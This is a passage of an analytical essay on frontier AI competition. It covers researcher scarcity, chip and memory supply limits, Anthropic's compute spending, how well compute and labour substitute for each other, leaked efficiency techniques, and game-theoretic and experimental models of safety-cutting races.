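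Choosing which experiments to run seems to be part of that other work. Google DeepMind reported in October that most code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to them. According to 이, the scarcest knowledge is which data a team threw out, which experiments failed and what to change in the next model. 宁 estimates that one bad setting can make a large training run collapse and waste tens of millions of yuan in a few days, so it makes sense to pay several million for someone who prevents one collapse.

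A program can test most code within minutes, but checking a decision about a training run may take weeks and a large part of a company's chips. AI therefore has far fewer examples to learn such decisions from, and a company has more reason to want an experienced person in charge. But AI could eventually do this work too. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude already chose a better next step than human researchers 64 per cent of the time.

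Anthropic's own growth can support either side. Its research staff grew by about 150 per cent in a year, on the figures 宁 cites, which hardly suggests that AI has made researchers unnecessary. AI may even make each one worth more, since one person can now direct more work. (The same figures give a median stay of only 0.8 years, but that isn't evidence of people leaving. If a team grows from 100 to 250, at least 60 per cent of its members have been there for less than a year.)

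Anthropic has plenty of cash for salaries. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion. That cash isn't really spare, because Anthropic has also committed to spending about $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, but even several thousand salaries of $2 million would be small compared with that commitment. For a company in this position, extra revenue is more useful for chips than for people. A smaller rival that can't match such salaries has much more to gain from new investment.

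### How to tell if the shortage is easing

Lower pay would not by itself show that researchers had become less scarce. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend over $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, and 宁 expects salaries to come under pressure if that spending exceeds their cash and ability to borrow. Pay would then fall because employers had less money. If pay fell while companies hired more people, the supply of researchers must have grown. If pay and hiring both fell while research continued at the same pace, AI would probably be doing more of the work.

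Pay in shares complicates this, because a fall in a company's value cuts its staff's pay even if the labour market hasn't changed. Cash salaries, and the premium companies pay for experience with large training runs, would be better measures. So far, published figures mostly show pay rising.

Jones's model suggests another test, which is to track the share of research spending that goes to people. That share rises if AI only gets better at the tasks it already does, and falls if AI takes over tasks that people used to do. Companies would need to report the cost of AI that does research separately from the cost of training and experiments, which they rarely do. OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute running AI programmers grew a hundredfold in six months is partial evidence, but it doesn't show which tasks those programs took over.

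If companies without veterans of the leading laboratories began to reach the frontier, that would also be evidence that capable people can acquire the experience themselves. DeepSeek has come close with a small staff, and it still recruits mainly in China. Its success suggests that they can do so in a few years, provided they have enough chips to practise on.

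## How far money can buy chips, and whether chips can replace researchers

A company with new money can order chips at once, but it may wait years for them. Suppliers have already promised much of what they will make in 2027, so a buyer who wants chips sooner usually has to get ones that would otherwise go to someone else. The more good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, the less it holds back research.

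### From silicon to a working data centre

The part of an AI chip that does the calculating is called logic. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the logic. TSMC then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. The finished chips go into servers in a data centre with a very large power supply.

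TSMC makes a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. A buyer would therefore wait about four months if every step had spare capacity, and much longer if capacity had to be added.

| Step | Time to add capacity | Supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Two years or more | Short, and likely to get shorter in 2027 |
| Memory | Up to four years or more | Shortest, with much of the output for 2027 and 2028 already promised |
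| Packaging | One to two years | Short |
| Data centre and power | Months in an existing building, often years with a new grid connection | Varies by site |

TSMC has nearly 25 building projects under way, according to Wallstreetcn. Its second plant in Arizona is standing but will not start production until the third quarter of 2027. Another plant in Tainan, for the 3-nanometre chips that most new AI chips use, should start in the first half of 2028. One of SK Hynix's new $13 billion memory plants will open only in 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

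Packaging capacity has grown fastest. According to Epoch AI's figures, TSMC could package roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 70,000 two years later. But packaging equipment now takes eight months to arrive, and TSMC is considering raising packaging prices by 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

Smaller parts, such as lasers and circuit boards, can also hold up a data centre, according to a manager at the chip company Broadcom (Jacobs, 2026, *Broadcom sounds the alarm*). Power is the least predictable step, because a grid connection can wait on permits, lawsuits and equipment. Anthropic lists all of these among the risks to its business (UA.News, 2026, *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*). In June 2026 the American energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority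 to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*).

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the tightest constraint on AI chip supply in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory as the tightest since then, with no relief expected before the end of 2027. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reports that by September 2026 TSMC was also short of packaging and of its two newest generations of logic chips.

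Memory still looks like the worst shortage. SK Hynix thinks it could last through 2030, and has long-term agreements for more than half its capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Micron has promised over 75 per cent of its output for the 2027 financial year and expects supply to get "much tighter" (The Tribune, *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*). Memory makers benefit from such forecasts because worried customers sign longer contracts. But customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, which they probably wouldn't do if they could get memory elsewhere.

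### Who gives up the chips

Suppose suppliers can make only 100 chips this year, and an AI company with new money wants ten more than it had planned to buy. If it bids high enough, it gets them and other buyers get ten fewer. If those buyers are also AI developers, the company gains on its rivals, but the AI field as a whole has no more compute than before. The field gains ten chips only if they would otherwise have gone to buyers outside AI, such as phone makers.

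In 2025, AI companies could take manufacturing capacity for logic chips from phone makers, but they had to take memory and packaging capacity mostly from one another. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic.

AI companies are running out of logic-chip capacity to take from phones. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre production to rise from just under 60 per cent in 2026 to 86 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the wafers now used for phones would make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. But those chips would also need high-bandwidth memory, which takes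 up about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory.

Even the largest buyers cannot always get more chips. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for extra production (Maruccia, *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*). Amazon has since obtained more 3-nanometre capacity, but TSMC supplied it by changing how it divides its output among customers.

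Much of the additional money therefore goes to higher prices. According to the growth figure in 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (2026), SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.3 times that of a year earlier. About 80 per cent of that revenue was operating profit, but the company's spending on new capacity will rise by only about a third this year. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft expected higher component prices to take up about $25 billion of a $190 billion capital budget. The supply of memory, like the supply of researchers, is inelastic in the short run and more elastic over several years.

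Suppliers have reason to build cautiously, because a factory takes years to pay for itself and demand could collapse before then. SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value by October because investors feared that spending on AI would slow down. SemiAnalysis notes that the AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. So if ChatGPT's release set off the boom, some of the plants that the boom is funding will open about five years after that release.

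TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion a year on capital investment and plans to spend more in 2026 to 2028 than it did in 2023 to 2025 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The company says that demand exceeds supply even after accounting for its customers' finances and the power available to them, and that supply will be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, 2026).

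Long contracts protect the companies that signed them early. Some buyers have reserved memory output three to four years ahead. If a rival raises money in 2026 by pointing to another company's product, much of the memory for 2027 and 2028 is already taken, and the rival has to persuade an earlier buyer to give some up.

### From Claude's revenue to Anthropic's research

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, contains the best public figures on how a product pays for research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses them to estimate how the company divides its compute.

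| In billions of dollars | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Compute for paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Compute for free use of Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

In 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27 per cent of its compute bill on serving paying customers. After paying for that, marketing and the fees of partners who resell Claude, it kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. Compute for training, research and internal use cost about 36 cents. Sales of Claude could therefore cover all of Anthropic's research compute, with money left over for salaries.

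But Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 did not fund the chips it was using then, because it usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It must have ordered most of those chips between mid-2024 and mid-2025, when its sales could not have paid for them. In 2025 its revenue was $4.6 billion and it spent $7.3 billion on compute, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors covered the difference because they expected Claude to sell. As demand grew faster than capacity, revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

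A company that waits for sales before ordering chips might launch a product in January, see by April that it is popular, and book more capacity then. The chips would start work between April and October of the next year. If the next large training run took three months, the company would have a better model, funded by the product's revenue, about 18 to 24 months after launch. That is several times as long as the lag between the leading developers and their closest followers, so a rival will usually have matched the product long before its revenue funds a larger training run. An investor who pays for chips before the sales come in can remove the first few months of the delay, or more, but not the wait for the chips.

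Anthropic can get chips sooner if it pays more. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded its capacity, and it bought $5 billion of compute on short-term commitments. These cost significantly more than its long-term agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). They helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. The chips already existed, so the purchase can't have added much to the world's supply that quarter.

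A developer's customers and researchers also compete for the same chips. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and says that demand has consistently exceeded supply. If it had offered no paid or free products in the first half of 2026, it could have used about 50% more compute for research. So deployment slows a developer's research a little at first but speeds it up considerably later. A developer that stopped selling products like Claude would quickly gain compute for research, then fall behind unless investors replaced the lost revenue.

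The agreements Anthropic has signed will take up much of its later revenue. Tom's Hardware puts the total for the deals in the October prospectus at $782 billion to $807 billion. An amended filing a week later gave $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months and about half before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. That total leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips and over $20 billion with the chip company AMD, because those deals have no fixed price. Anthropic's compute cost about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The $69.8 billion due within 12 months is about 75 per cent more than a year of compute would cost at that rate.

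These totals mix firm minimums with sums that Anthropic may never spend, because some of the cost depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver (The Indian Express, 2026). But Anthropic can't easily avoid most of the spending. An earlier draft listed $518 billion of commitments, and Anthropic could not cancel about 80 per cent of that or had to pay it whether or not it used the chips, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It has to keep selling to pay the rest, so a long delay in releasing new models is much more expensive than it was in 2022.

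### Catching up by buying chips

Elon Musk's company xAI got its chips much faster than 12 to 18 months. In 2024, when it was about a year old, it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days by its own account, and doubled the number in another 92. It saved time by taking over a disused factory and generating power on site with gas turbines, but it did not make Nvidia produce chips any faster. CNBC reported that June that Musk had told Nvidia to send his other companies 12,000 chips that Tesla, his car company, had reserved.

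Grok 3, which xAI trained in Memphis, was close to the best model available when it came out in February 2025. By late 2026 three other companies led the field, and xAI, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceXAI, was renting chips to one of them, Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the compute, which it expects to do in December. The first agreement between them dates from May, so Anthropic is getting a great deal of compute in about seven months. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

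Spending on compute therefore took a new company near the frontier in less than two years, but did not keep it there. The rental suggests that Anthropic, with its customers and research staff, valued the chips more than SpaceXAI did. SpaceXAI may still have had a use for them in its own research, but chosen to rent them out for $3.1 billion a month.

Chinese developers can't buy more computing power so easily. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips.

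A single site may not be typical of a country. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing performance in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic has a vested interest in such figures, but Epoch AI's estimate supports the same conclusion.

Chinese developers are still only months behind despite having so few chips. They have probably stayed this close through efficient methods, distillation and rented chips rather than by replacing chips with more researchers, since DeepSeek's staff is far smaller than Anthropic's.

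### How well researchers and chips replace each other

A developer short of chips can plan its experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and think harder about the results. A developer short of researchers can run many experiments and see what works. Economists describe how well this sort of exchange works with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. If *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour and *γ* is the weight of compute, research effort is

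*F* = [*γK*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>.

The elasticity of substitution is *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). When *σ* is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the result.

Take *ρ* = −0.2, which makes *σ* about 0.83, and give compute and labour equal weights. Start with *K* = *L* = 1, so that *F* = 1, then increase labour while compute stays the same. Ten times the labour gives 2.8 times the effort. A hundred times gives 6 times, and a million times about 24. As *L* grows without limit, *L*<sup>−0.2</sup> falls to zero and *F* approaches

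(0.5)<sup>−5</sup> = 32.

If progress is proportional to effort, unlimited research labour would speed up progress by at most 32 times. With the crowding exponent of 0.6 used earlier, the limit is 8 times.

The same function gives the number of researchers that a rival would need to match a leader with ten times its chips.

| *σ* | *ρ* | Most that unlimited labour can multiply effort | Researchers needed to match a leader with ten times the chips |
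|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | No limit | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 0 | No limit | 10 times as many |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | About 80 times as many |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 | No number is enough |

If *σ* is 2.58, a rival short of chips should spend its money on hiring. If *σ* is 0.83 or less, hiring alone will not make up for the shortage, especially since so few people can build a frontier model.

### Two answers from the same data

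Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate *σ* for frontier AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs uses more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and *σ* measures how strongly it responds:

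ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + constant,

where *H* is the number of staff, *w* their average pay and *r* the price of compute (a different *r* from the returns to research). Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over those years, and the companies' use of compute per employee grew so much that Whitfill and Wu estimate *σ* at 2.58. At that value, a doubling of wages relative to compute prices leads a company to use about six times as much compute per employee. Researchers and compute look like good substitutes.

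But researchers may learn little about a large model from an experiment on a small one, and frontier models kept growing. So Whitfill and Wu tried a version in which research depends on how many experiments near the size of the frontier model a company can run, instead of on its raw compute. That number is the company's research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run, multiplied by a constant for how much it can learn from smaller tests. If research compute and the compute in a frontier training run both grow tenfold, the number stays the same.

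In this version, the estimate of *σ* is −0.10. *σ* can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, more researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

The answers differ because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on machines. Judged by the falling price of compute, this suggests that they were using machines in place of people. But if the price that matters is that of a useful experiment, which rose, it suggests that companies kept paying because researchers could not do without the experiments.

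The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their pay figures are reliable for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, but they filled in many of the others from job advertisements and salary websites.

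The first version has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not change its estimate. Doing so lowers the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. The estimate also falls to 1.49 when only data since 2020 is used, and to 0.89, below the threshold, when the price of compute is calculated another way, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as similar. The second version's estimate stays close to zero or below in every check.

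Whether AI research can speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips depends partly on whether chips can replace researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the two are substitutes, the answer depends on the returns to research, *r*. If they are complements, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

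Better software may offer a way around the limit by reducing the compute needed to run both experiments and AI researchers. If one improvement halves the compute needed for both, the same chips can run twice as many of each, doubling research effort. But if a developer uses the savings to train a larger frontier model, each frontier experiment needs as much compute as before, and the limit remains. A developer could avoid this by keeping its models the same size for a while, at the risk of falling behind a rival with larger ones.

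Chips could also replace researchers more directly. Once an AI can do a researcher's whole job, a company can run it on some of its chips and use the rest for experiments. Doubling the chips would then double both the research labor and the computing power for experiments. Having plenty of chips would make up for a shortage of talent, but not the reverse. Anthropic's $800 billion of commitments would therefore buy far more of a lead than they do now.

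### When a compute-saving technique leaks

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, in their 2023 paper *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of techniques that save compute. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the one with the most chips, can train a better model with the chips it has.

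Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the rival has 10, and some dangerous capability takes 25 to train. A new technique then cuts the compute needed for any given result to a third, which is equivalent to having three times the chips.

| Who has the technique | Leader's effective compute | Rival's effective compute | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| The leader only | 300 | 10 | 30 times |
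| Both | 300 | 30 | 10 times |

If the leader finds the technique and it leaks, the rival passes the 25 units needed to train the dangerous model. The leader's advantage falls from thirtyfold to tenfold, the ratio of their chips, and a second leak would likewise erase the advantage from the next technique. If the rival finds the technique and publishes it, as DeepSeek did with much of its work, the leader moves from 100 units to 300 and can reach capabilities that nobody had before, sooner than it otherwise would. The gap in chips stays the same.

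Some techniques help large training runs more than small ones, so publishing them would widen the leader's advantage. With the yearly savings given earlier (2.5-fold for frontier models and 1.5-fold for small ones), the leader would go from 100 to 250 and the rival from 10 to 15, increasing the advantage from tenfold to almost seventeenfold.

The time a rival saves depends on how fast it is growing in other ways. If its effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year and a leaked technique multiplies it by *k*, the leak saves

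12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months.

A leaked result helps a rival most when the rival is short of chips. If the result cuts the compute needed to a third, it saves six months for a rival whose effective compute grows ninefold a year, and a full year for one whose effective compute grows only threefold because it can't get more chips.

Anthropic argues in its policy paper that better algorithms multiply compute instead of replacing it, since finding them takes a great many experiments. It offers this as a reason why a lead in chips will last. For the same reason, a rival short of chips also gains a lot from a leak, which lets it skip those experiments. If finding the technique took as much compute as the leader uses in nine days, the rival in the example would have needed all its chips for three months.

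Techniques that reduce the compute needed to run models can also free chips for research. If a company that uses 60 per cent of its chips to serve customers halved the compute needed for each answer, it could use 75 per cent more for research. Anthropic, which uses 27 per cent, would gain about 18 per cent. Either company might prefer to use the freed chips to serve more customers, and its research would then benefit later, through revenue.

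Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the developers with the most compute to reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread. Governments and companies can use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. If the rival in the example needed another ten months to reach 25 units without the technique, a leak of the technique would eliminate all ten months. The leader would keep its full lead in chips, but governments and companies would lose that time to prepare for a second developer with the dangerous model.

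## How rivals respond to a release or a delay

A release shows rivals how far ahead or behind they are, even if they copy nothing. That knowledge can make them hurry, take risks or give up. A leader that delays a release or a training run gives rivals time to catch up.

### A race in which precautions cost time

Bostrom's worry about close races has a mathematical version, which he worked out with two colleagues before his paper on openness. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

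*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

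A smaller gap therefore makes a disaster more likely. If *e* is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6, the risk is 40 per cent. If the runner-up copies enough from a product to halve the lead, the risk rises to 70 per cent. The model doesn't include calendar time, though, so we can't use it to judge the harm from an earlier date.

Armstrong and his colleagues also worked out how the risk depends on what the teams know. Their formulas give these figures for two teams, where *x* is the winner's capability.

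| What each team knows | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Risk if *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 | Risk if *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 42% | 42% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from the top two teams having similar capabilities. If capabilities vary a lot (a high *μ*), the top two teams are more likely to be close than every team is to be weak.

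Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. But a developer that launches a product today already has a fair idea of its own capability, and the launch mainly informs its rivals. The relevant comparison is therefore between the last two rows, where publicity raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent in one case and lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent in the other.

The number of teams can matter more than whether they know one another's capabilities. When *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, with five teams instead of two, the risk is about 67 per cent whether or not they have that knowledge. So if the model is roughly right, a launch that draws new companies into the race does more harm than one that only shows existing companies how their capabilities compare.

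### When a small lead decides the race

In that model the best score always wins, however narrow the margin. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for races in which a small lead only slightly raises the chance of winning. It calls a race more decisive when a small lead raises that chance more.

Suppose that a competitor's chance of winning is proportional to its performance raised to some power *k*. A competitor that performs 10 per cent better than its only rival then has a 52 per cent chance of winning if *k* = 1, and a 72 per cent chance if *k* = 10.

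More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When capabilities are revealed, competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close may cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, on balance, a race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless the race is highly decisive.

They were modelling states that adopt a dangerous military technology, so their results may not carry over to companies. Coming first in the market for AI models does not look very decisive at present, because a company with the second- or third-best model can still earn billions of dollars. That could change once AI does the research. In the earlier example with returns to research above 1, a two-month lead grew into an elevenfold advantage in software. Publishing capabilities might then become more dangerous just when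 governments most need to know about them.

### Sharing in return for restraint

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager argue in their 2022 paper *The IAEA Solution* that a leader may share technology with a laggard in exchange for its agreement not to race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not using it for weapons.

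Both sides have to prefer the bargain to the race. Suppose we add a bargain to Armstrong and colleagues' model, with *e* at 0.5 and the leader ahead by 0.2. If they race, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the outcome is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the laggard. If the laggard stays out and the leader takes every precaution, the outcome is worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard.

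The laggard does better in the second case, but it has a reason to break its promise. Once the leader has slowed down to be completely safe, the laggard can overtake it with a safety of just under 0.8, which is worth almost 0.8 to the laggard. The leader therefore has to offer another 0.3 in benefits, which leaves it with 0.7, still more than the 0.4 it would get from racing.

In general, the leader has to offer *e* − Δ. If Δ is smaller than *e*, the leader gains (1 − *e*)(1 − Δ/*e*) from the bargain. This gain falls to zero at *e* = 1, so fierce enemies have no reason to bargain.

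If the leader shares know-how that cuts its lead from 0.2 to 0.1, cheating becomes worth 0.9 to the laggard, and the leader has to offer more. The best things to share benefit the laggard in peace without helping it in the race, such as finished medicines or access to a model that does not help with AI research. The leader also has to be able to check that the laggard is keeping its promise.

An ordinary product launch is a poor version of this bargain, because a rival gets the benefits without promising anything.

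In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard without such a deal will not use a risky technology before it has caught up if the competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. This finding does not cover a capable laggard in a very hostile competition.

### An experiment with an artificial race

These models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed the choices of people recruited online and paired as rival companies. Every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned a player 1.4 units more per round, whatever the other player chose.

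The race lasted at least five rounds. Each round from the fifth on had a one in five chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player who went furthest won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

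At 90 per cent, two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds could expect about 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 7. But a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who never did would win outright and could expect about 99. Both players would do well if they could trust each other to choose Safe, but each was strongly tempted to choose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Participants did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent; the difference was only about 0.03 standard deviations. People who were more willing to gamble in a separate task also did not choose Unsafe more often.

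The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. It differed from the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, apparently because its members chose Unsafe more often. One caption gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and discussion point to more Unsafe play at the lowest risk.

The more interesting findings come from an unplanned analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. In a simple version, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it about 70 per cent of the time. In the preregistered type of analysis, the effect was much smaller (about 1.3 times for a participant who had just played Safe) and narrowly missed statistical significance.

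The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048). In another version, which left out what the participant did in the first round, the effect was smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

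Every pair competed and every participant could see the opponent's progress, so we can't tell how people would have behaved without a rival or without that information. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Each player's choices also depended on everything that had happened before, so the correlation between one player's move and the other's next move doesn't prove that the first caused the second.

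Still, if people tend to match what their rivals do, they may match caution as well as recklessness. The race to the top depends on companies matching each other's caution. But OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

### Google after ChatGPT

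Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-known case of one company's release changing another's behaviour. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, announced in May 2021. In August 2022 it began letting a limited number of people try LaMDA in an app, under tight restrictions. CNBC reported that after ChatGPT came out, Google's leaders told staff that the company had more to lose than a small start-up if a chatbot gave false answers.

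In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". A month later the newspaper reported that Google planned to show more than 20 new AI products in 2023, speed up its review process and reassess how much risk it should accept. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February and opened it to the public on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. The announcement included a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

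Google learned from ChatGPT's release that the public wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes. It almost certainly knew how to build one already, since it had invented the transformer and had trained LaMDA more than a year earlier. After OpenAI released a flawed product, Google became more willing to do the same, which fits the idea that companies match the risks their rivals take.

But a faster release does not necessarily mean faster research. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and the combined team released its first Gemini models that December. If competition with OpenAI caused the merger, ChatGPT may have made Google's research more efficient, apart from any effect on investment. But Google might have merged them anyway to stop two expensive teams from duplicating work. Nobody outside Google knows when it would have released LaMDA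 or combined its laboratories if OpenAI had waited.

### What Anthropic gave up with Mythos

In October 2026, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Selected partners had access from April, so for part of that time the model was neither secret nor generally available. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary critical of Anthropic's safety announcements, quotes Amodei's post.

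How much of its lead a developer loses through such a wait depends on how its rivals make progress. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in month 0. An American rival will match it in month 6 through its own research. A Chinese rival relies on copying, so it will match the model seven months after its release.

| | Release in month 0 | Release in month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| American rival catches up | Month 6 | Month 6 |
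| Anthropic's time on the market before then | 6 months | 2 months |
| Chinese rival catches up | Month 7 | Month 11 |

The wait cuts Anthropic's time alone on the market by two-thirds. But its lead in ability over the American rival stays the same, and its lead over the Chinese rival grows by four months. Anthropic can also use the model in its own research during the wait. Amodei's remark is therefore most plausible if it refers to Anthropic's lead in released products.

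ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. The estimate relies partly on a calculation by IFP. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead, and IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation.

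If American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The real gap might then stay the same or widen. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* extends the argument to slower development, which would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms and models to steal.

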